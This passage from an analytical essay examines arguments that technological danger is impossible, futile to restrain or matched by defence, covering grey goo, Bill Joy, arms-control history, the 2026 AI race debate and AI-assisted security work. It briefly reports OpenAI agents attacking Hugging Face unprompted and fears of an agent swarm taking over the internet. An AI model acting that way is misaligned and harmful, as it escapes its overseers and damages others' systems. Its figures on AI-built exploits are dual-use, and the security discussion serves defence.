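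If Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible, then active shields would be both impossible and unnecessary, and the benefits described in *Engines of Creation* would be impossible too. The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2003) wrote in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that Smalley's position "denies both the promise and the peril". Smalley could hold this position consistently because he worked on carbon nanotubes and didn't need assemblers. But anyone who promised the benefits of assemblers could not also use his argument to dismiss their dangers.

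Someone who is unsure can combine the two reassurances. Suppose she is 90% confident that grey goo is impossible, expects that somebody will eventually release it if it is possible, and thinks a shield would stop it half the time. She should then put the chance of disaster at 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, assuming that someone builds the shield. If nobody builds it because she has persuaded them that Smalley is right, the chance is 10%.

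The impossibility argument probably discouraged preparation in the United States. In 2003, while Congress was considering a bill on nanotechnology research, a proposed study of molecular manufacturing (Drexler's later name for his goal) became a study of "molecular self-assembly". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes industry representative Mark Modzelewski as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing anyway in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing might work, and recommended experiments.

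### Freitas's calculation

In April 2000, the month the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay in Wired brought grey goo to a wide audience, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to work out how much warning a shield would have. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) estimated that the smallest machine able to digest living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, about 109 doublings would in theory use up the carbon in every living thing in roughly three hours.

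But replicators would give off heat as they worked, and this would make the fastest ones conspicuous. Freitas put the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. He assumed that building each kilogram of replicator would release 100 megajoules of heat, Drexler's estimate for processes that nobody had designed to save energy. Converting the biosphere would then release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Sunlight already heats the Earth at a rate of about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and another 10¹⁶ watts would warm the surface by about 4°C. Freitas thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. Replicators that stayed within the limit would need

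5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Replicators could also work faster and let the planet get hotter. People would notice them sooner but have less time to respond. The table gives rounded times from Freitas's paper for the final stage, when heat limits how fast the replicators can work. The right-hand column assumes the replicators keep the surface just below the boiling point of water, since boiling would interfere with their food supply.

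| Heat released per kilogram built | Time with 4°C of warming | Time just below boiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Most of the reassurance comes from the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had calculated that extremely efficient machines might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas replied that no known design could do this, and that even living things, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. This argument is reasonable for early machines but weaker as a permanent limit, because engineers might improve on those machines.

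In Freitas's favour, heat would start to slow the replicators early. In one of his examples, the slowdown begins when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter, and converting the rest takes another seven months. A defence that was ready when the slowdown began could save nearly everything.

He also described a harder case, in which tiny solar-powered replicators build themselves from the gases in the air and completely block out the sun in about two days. Existing instruments could detect them when they reached 1% of the necessary number, about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. An instrument a million times more sensitive would extend the warning to only about 14 hours, because the replicators multiply exponentially.

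Freitas proposed to clear the air of replicators by launching 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites, about one per town. Together the robots would spread a net around the planet and sweep the whole atmosphere in 24 hours. He expected them to catch up even if the replicators had already darkened the sky, because the replicators would then be short of sunlight and would no longer multiply exponentially. But people would have to make and distribute the robots beforehand.

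Freitas worried more about deliberate attacks than accidents, which he thought very unlikely to produce such a complicated machine. While hostile replicators are still multiplying, defenders have some advantages because they can concentrate on fighting and it usually takes less effort to wreck a machine than to build one. Once the replicators stop copying themselves and start destroying things, Freitas thought only advance preparation would remain fully effective. He therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage in the wild, continuous infrared monitoring from satellites, and a long programme of research on defences. Anyone who cites the 20 months as reassurance leaves out these conditions.

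### Factories that cannot run wild

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, and that a desktop factory with tiny parts fixed inside it would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler described this factory as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. It could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially, but no part of it could survive by eating grass.

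This approach improved on both earlier reassurances because it removed the dangerous feature without giving up the benefits. It wasn't entirely new. Drexler said researchers had begun to abandon small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. The publisher's press release, reproduced as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), called the new approach "inherently safe". Drexler was more careful. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" because nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering, but he said that physical law did not forbid it and that the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology. A Sydney newspaper reported that he now thought there was "nothing to fear", then two sentences later quoted his warning about powerful non-replicating weapons.

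The lack of an incentive is a good argument that accidents are unlikely, because a company has no reason to add a digestive system to a printer. But an attacker might want the features that a manufacturer would leave out, so the argument is weak when applied to deliberate misuse.

Freitas later looked for a physical reason why grey goo might fail even if factories worked. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, he wrote that, by his calculations, some diamond-building reactions were very reliable at about −190°C but might be unreliable at room temperature. A desktop factory could be refrigerated, but a microscopic replicator in a forest could not, and one misplaced atom might ruin the copy it was making. He asked for $30,000 to study the question. If he was right, dangerous replicators would be impossible but useful factories would still be possible, a much better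 result for an optimist than Smalley's.

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report on nanotechnology. They had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and gave priority to manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, which companies were already producing. They advised industry to avoid releasing these materials into the environment until scientists knew more about them. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos. The academies were right to give this existing hazard priority over self-replicating machines, which might never be built.

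### Where molecular manufacturing stands

As of December 2026 nobody has built Drexler's assembler or his desktop factory, though Kurzweil predicted in 2003 that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Chemists have made simpler molecular machines, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel prize for this work. In 2013 a group at the University of Manchester built a molecule that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order, but it took hours to make each bond. A ribosome makes many bonds a second. Around 2015 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that experts still disagreed about whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. Few academics worked on it directly, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. Drexler now works mainly on AI.

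No one has built an assembler in forty years of trying, which is some evidence for Smalley's claim that it is impossible and stronger evidence against predictions that one would arrive soon. But few people have tried, and molecular manufacturing never had a programme comparable to the ones that built the atomic bomb or put people on the Moon, so it is hard to tell from this record whether an assembler is impossible or only very difficult.

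History provides no evidence about whether active shields would work, because nobody has built one or anything for it to stop. Grey goo can't be counted with the ozone hole as a danger that societies coped with, because it has never happened. Listing it among the failed predictions of doom therefore can't show that a defence would have been ready in time.

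## Bill Joy and the claim that restraint is futile

Bill Joy doubted that any defence against the most dangerous technologies would be ready in time, so he proposed not building those technologies. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Many of the people who answered him argued that restraint was futile.

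### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered organism or a tiny machine can copy itself, he wrote, so the damage from a single mistake can keep growing. Building a nuclear weapon also requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that people would eventually need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give individuals a power that only states had held.

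Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy. He also thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Drexler's shield, for example, might malfunction like an overactive immune system and attack the biosphere.

Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant limiting the development of some technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the United States reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it would be safer if it never developed them. He admitted that policing the relinquishment of commercial technologies would require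 inspections on an unprecedented scale and that people would lose some privacy.

Joy did not say which research should stop. He also thought the breakthrough needed to build molecular assemblers was quite likely by about 2020, but it did not happen.

### The replies

Joy's alarm began with a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, who answered him in several essays and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argued that dangerous and useful research draw on the same knowledge and advance through thousands of small steps, so a society could avoid the danger only by giving up almost all research. He argued that such a ban would deprive patients of cures and require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and that any work that escaped it would go underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise.

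The claim about underground research goes beyond futility to what Hirschman called perversity, since it implies that restraint makes the danger worse.

Joy's premise strengthens Kurzweil's objection. Restraint becomes more valuable as a technology gets easier to misuse, but it also becomes harder to enforce. If someone can make a plague with only knowledge and a cheap laboratory, enforcing a ban means watching everyone who has both.

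Joy had asked for limits on certain technologies, and Kurzweil also accepted narrow limits. He supported the Foresight Institute's guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the wild. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in The New York Times condemning American officials for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. By then they disagreed mainly about how much to restrict. The objection that restraint requires a totalitarian state does not apply to a rule as narrow as not publishing one genome.

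John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid objected to Joy's claim that society was rushing ahead with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid began with the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. They argued that both kinds of forecaster overlook the society around a technology. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements all influence how a technology develops. Public resistance to genetically modified food, for instance, had recently forced large companies to change their plans.

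Brown and Duguid's reply is a good answer to fatalism, but it is also evidence against the futility argument. If institutions can redirect a technology, restraint can work, and warnings like Joy's help institutions learn that they need to act, as warnings about the ozone layer did. The reply is weaker against the disaster Joy feared most. Protesters and courts had years to respond to genetically modified crops, but a self-replicating weapon might spread before anyone could respond.

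The physicist Freeman Dyson replied to Joy in "The Future Needs Us!", a 2003 essay in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that biologists had long restrained themselves, including at Asilomar, and had helped to end the American biological weapons programme. He then compared Joy's proposal with the censorship of books, citing John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which opposed the licensing of printing. Milton argued that good and harm come from the same material, so a censor who removes one also removes the other. Dyson granted that people in Milton's time had reason to fear books, because religious writings had helped to cause terrible wars.

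The comparison with books is a fair warning about what censors destroy, but people can answer a bad book with a better one, and a released plague may have no equivalent answer. Dyson's examples of self-restraint are more useful because they show that scientists can give up specific dangerous work without a police state.

### What happened when people tried restraint

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four at the time, and today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

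Kennedy was warning about what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. In 1968 governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The United States also promised to defend many of its allies, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work on a bomb. These efforts don't explain the whole gap between Kennedy's fear and the outcome, because some countries would never have built a bomb anyway. But Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan had all begun work on one and then stopped. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and did not, so those who can build a dangerous technology don't always build it.

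The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s before falling to roughly 12,000.

The leading nuclear powers did sometimes restrain themselves. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but the treaty survived. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground.

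Biological weapons are a much worse precedent for Joy's argument. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development. It had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992. Joy praised the convention in 2000 without mentioning the Soviet programme.

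The Soviet programme shows that a treaty without inspections can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the American decision was futile. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little. A large American programme would also have produced more pathogens, more trained specialists and more chances of an accident, so restraint can be worthwhile even when a rival keeps building weapons.

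Ken Alibek, the former second in command of the main Soviet organisation, moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections could have corrected while it still mattered.

Restraint has so far lasted better for heritable human genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice. A third child from He's experiment was born in 2019. By late 2025 no other case had become public, although several American start-ups had announced research toward it.

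### What made restraint hold or fail

| What people gave up | Could others detect cheating? | Who could do it | Military value | Cost of giving it up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Often, because the plants are large | Dozens of states | Very high | High, but lower for states with a nuclear-armed ally | Nine states have them, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
| Testing in the atmosphere | Yes | A few states | Moderate | Low, because underground tests were still allowed | All three original signatories complied |
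| Biological weapons | Rarely | Many states | Disputed | Low for the United States | The United States stopped, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Heritable genome editing | Sometimes, after a birth | Many laboratories | None | Low, since embryo screening can prevent most inherited disease | One known violator by late 2025 |

Four cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest how the conditions interact. Restraint is easy when nobody has much to gain from breaking it, which explains why it has mostly held for genome editing even though many laboratories have the skills. When a technology has great military value, governments want to know whether their rivals are complying, which they could often find out for nuclear programmes but rarely for biological ones.

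The number of actors seems to matter less than Kurzweil's argument implies. Two superpowers were enough for the biological weapons ban to fail, while dozens of potential nuclear states continued to show restraint. Having fewer actors does make an agreement easier to negotiate and leaves fewer places to inspect.

Restraint can fail when a weapon has high military value and war has begun, as it did with poison gas. Many of the major powers promised in 1899 not to use shells to spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead, and its enemies soon used gas as well.

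### The race to build AI

In debates about AI, the futility argument usually includes the claim that if careful developers stop, careless ones will get ahead, so the careful ones do more good by continuing. Some people make the same argument about countries, as Leavy (2026) does in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that competition between companies could become an arms race in which safety suffered. Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was then working at OpenAI. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

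The race argument can be true, but the people who act on it help to create the race. A developer speeds up because it expects its rivals to, and its rivals see this and conclude that they were right to hurry.

A simple invented game shows how people who would all prefer to go slowly can still end up racing. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

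| Your choice | If your rival slows | If your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

You do best if you both slow down and worst if you slow alone, and your rival has the same payoffs. Your choice therefore depends on *p*, the chance that your rival will slow. Slowing gives you 4*p* on average, and racing gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each developer thinks the other has a 60% chance of slowing, both will race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by slowing.

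In this game, inspectors can solve the problem by giving each side good reason to trust the other. A politician who announces that the rival will never slow down makes the problem worse, because the rival hears it too and becomes less willing to slow down.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is not enough and an agreement needs penalties for cheating. Developers may see their situation this way if they think the winner will control a powerful AI system, but they have much less reason to want to win if they think the winner might lose control of it.

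Developers may also be racing a rival that doesn't exist. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joy points out that the work continued after Germany surrendered, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, argued against stopping. Joy suspects that momentum was the real reason, since the first test was only weeks away.

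In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that people rarely explain what leading in AI means, which abilities matter, how large the lead must be, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

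### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

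He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 that had changed, and he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
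2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This was a sensible place to start because evaluators inside an AI company, like inspectors at nuclear plants, can give rivals a reason to believe a promise.

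The response undermined the assumption that competitors would refuse. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. But public agreement requires little, and none of the three who agreed had yet given anything up.

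In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company that was winning suggested it. Like Brown and Duguid, he denied that the future of AI was inevitable, and he wanted regulation to change what companies find profitable.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball's *White House,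 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

The accord shows that rival companies can quickly agree on safety measures such as independent audits. But auditing is different from slowing down, and Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". A company can also abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

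### Stopping alone and stopping together

Someone can believe that stopping alone is futile and still support an agreement that binds everyone. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues against stopping alone. He says a company can take burdensome precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, only if it is ahead of its competitors. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up, and companies would end up taking bigger risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

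In effect, Decker treats a lead as a limited supply of time that a company should save until the time is needed. That makes sense if the dangerous period is years away and people will recognise it when it comes. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is correct, that would be a reason to use some of the time now.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objected that critics were attacking the weakest kind of pause. He proposed that a leading company stop trying to make its models more capable, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if no one else paused. These terms could make a large difference to whether a unilateral pause is worthwhile.

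Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 5% if the leading company carries on and 8% if it stops for good, because a more careless rival takes over. If everyone slowed down, the chance would be 2%. Stopping for good reduces the danger only if it has more than a 50% chance of persuading the others. If a temporary pause failed, the company might lose part of its lead, and the chance of disaster might rise to 5.5%. The pause would need only a little more than a one in seven chance of persuading the others to reduce the danger.

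Irving admits that a company making a conditional pause must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are following, and that companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence. Outside evaluators would make the judgment easier.

Amodei opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last belief more than he argues for it. Amodei conceded that although a leading company can pull others towards better practices, being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is the weakness of the race argument he relies on.

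In December he was more open to a pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support one if it was global and verifiable and included China. So he no longer treats every pause as undesirable, and his remaining objection is that some developers might not take part.

China might refuse to join a slowdown in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that its government will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to encourage a deal that binds both sides. The nuclear record supports part of this view, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries without the bomb much more than those that had it. A slowdown in AI would have to restrain the leaders, and the best precedent is the agreement to stop atmospheric nuclear tests,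 in which the main rivals gave up tests they could see each other conducting.

The largest AI training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But a data centre that trains new models can also run existing ones for customers, so inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing. Joy wrote in 2000 that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work looks like legitimate work. AI also has great military and commercial value, so an agreement would need better verification than the biological weapons ban had.

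Anthropic is meanwhile trying restraint on a small scale. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off the main training of its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Its competitors can use that time to slow down too or to catch up.

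## Computer security and the claim that defence will keep pace

Ray Kurzweil thought that broad restraint was futile, but that people could manage without it because their defences would keep pace with the dangers. Drexler's active shields don't exist, so nobody can test this claim on them. Computer security offers a better test because attackers and defenders have fought over software for decades.

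### Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses

A computer virus copies itself from one machine to another. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told an American congressional committee that people had once feared viruses would become sophisticated enough to destroy computer networks. Instead, he said, programmers had built up a kind of immune system, one response at a time and without a grand plan. Viruses still did damage, but it was small compared with the benefits of computers, and nobody proposed giving up the internet because of them. Kurzweil took "a small measure of comfort" from this when he considered self-replicating nanotechnology.

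He credited the success partly to openness. Programmers needed no licence, and the knowledge required to fight viruses was widely available. He argued that restricting this knowledge would have slowed the defenders and helped the attackers.

Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that a virus could sometimes be deadly, since hospitals use software to monitor patients in intensive care and pilots rely on it to land aircraft. He thought the viruses that were not deadly strengthened his argument, because people release them more readily and society fights them less hard when they do little harm. He argued that fewer people would want to release a replicator that could kill on a large scale, and that society would respond to it far more seriously.

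A reviewer at the security company Authentium (2007) called this view of virus writers naive and complained that Kurzweil had dismissed what criminals might do. Criminal gangs have since locked hospitals' records and demanded ransoms, knowing that patients might suffer. Kurzweil may still be right that most virus writers would stop short of killing people. Fewer attacks would help a great deal when each does limited damage, but much less against something that spreads by itself and kills, because one willing attacker may be enough.

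A strong response also has to arrive in time. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked the files on computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments. Society recovered, as Kurzweil would have predicted, but many hospitals were vulnerable because they had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

### When more effort helps the attacker

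Equal improvements in attack and defence can change the balance between them, as Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their model of software attacks, equal growth on both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. People who expect defence to keep pace usually assume that equal improvements leave the balance unchanged.

The model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The defender fixes whatever he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

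usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws, assuming both sides find the same number of them. The right-hand column, which is an addition to the model, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
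| 5 | 2.5 | More than 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When an attacker and a defender each know only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything they find, and more searching gives them more to use. Once each side has found half the flaws, the attacker increasingly finds ones the defender has already fixed, until the defender has found them all and the attacker has none left to use.

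On average, then, the attacker's position starts to weaken at the halfway point. But if one flaw is enough to break in, equal progress barely helps the defender until the very end. A defender who has fixed nine flaws out of ten still faces a 90% chance that an equally capable attacker knows the tenth.

Garfinkel and Dafoe made the simplifying assumption that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. Two sides using similar automated tools would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that programmers add no new flaws during the contest. This assumption favours the defender, because real programmers add flaws constantly. They concluded that automated searching could favour either side in the short run, but should favour defenders in the long run if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than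 new ones appear.

The same pattern appears in other conflicts where a defender can eventually cover every point of attack. An army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. Missile defence is different. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. If an enemy fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If the enemy fires a hundred, ten get through, even though the ship has kept pace by firing a hundred interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could escape this problem by surrounding itself with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

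Anyone who claims that defence will keep pace needs to say what kind of contest they mean. Keeping pace is enough if defenders can eventually close every gap, but not if each new weapon creates another gap and a single successful attack is fatal.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In the Garfinkel and Dafoe model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw and write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. A simple rule gives the number of known flaws that are waiting for repair at any time:

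open flaws = flaws found per day × average days to repair

If people find ten flaws a day and take 30 days to repair each one, 300 are unrepaired at any time. If better tools raise the rate to 100 a day and repairs still take 30 days, 3,000 are unrepaired. To keep the number at 300, people would have to finish each repair in three days.

The rule holds only if, over the long run, programmers fix flaws as fast as they are found. If they can fix only 20 of the 100 flaws found each day, the backlog keeps growing by 80 a day.

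In May 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic, which makes the model, said that checking, reporting and patching flaws were becoming the bottleneck.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws. Over the year these figures cover, that averages about 14 reports and fewer than two known fixes a day. Its models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws, but outside security firms had examined only 6,376. The firms confirmed that 94% of those were real, so false alarms explain little of the delay. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step.

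The gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed looks worse than it is, because many of the reports were recent and some of the flaws are minor. The flaws were there before anyone listed them, so a long list doesn't mean the software has become worse. The danger increases when attackers get tools that can find them too. A fix protects only the people who install it, and WannaCry spread mainly through computers that were missing an available patch.

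### Attackers' tools in 2026

An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to exploit it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this with flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Michał Zalewski, who created the bug-finding program afl-fuzz, was sceptical of talk of a turning point. In an online discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, he argued that programs like his had already automated at least 80% of the search for flaws, and that the world had survived after they found tens of thousands of bugs in important software. This is the adaptation argument, and here it has a good reference class, since the earlier tools did much the same job. But those tools mostly made programs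 crash, and a skilled person still had to work out whether the crash was useful. The Firefox results suggest that AI is taking over that step too, so the old record is a less reliable guide.

AI companies can help by letting defenders use a new model before attackers can. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which their makers can't take back. Once an open-weight model can find and exploit the same flaws as the new model, attackers can use it freely. If that took six months, defenders would have plenty of time to repair a browser that updates itself, but very little to repair hospital equipment or factory controls that may run for years without an update. The advantage disappears sooner if attackers misuse or steal a closed model.

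Companies can also create new weak points by adopting AI, which in the model's terms increases the number of flaws. If a firm lets an AI tool move money or change its systems, an attacker who hijacks the tool can do the same.

### Software with a proof

Formal verification aims to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so that defenders don't have to race attackers to find each one. An engineer states exactly what the program must or must never do, then writes a mathematical proof that it complies for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

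The obstacle to formal verification has always been the labour it requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Almost nobody would put that much work into verifying ordinary software.

Formal verification has since become much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs share. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion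 in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

These proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof did. The seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification says, whereas Claude proved that certain test programs built from the libraries would finish without crashing or misusing memory. A program could do that and still show one customer's records to another. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the code and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a relatively uncommon type of processor.

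Still, memory errors enable many serious attacks, and some of the limits are already easing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a whole program on x86, the type of processor in most servers and many personal computers.

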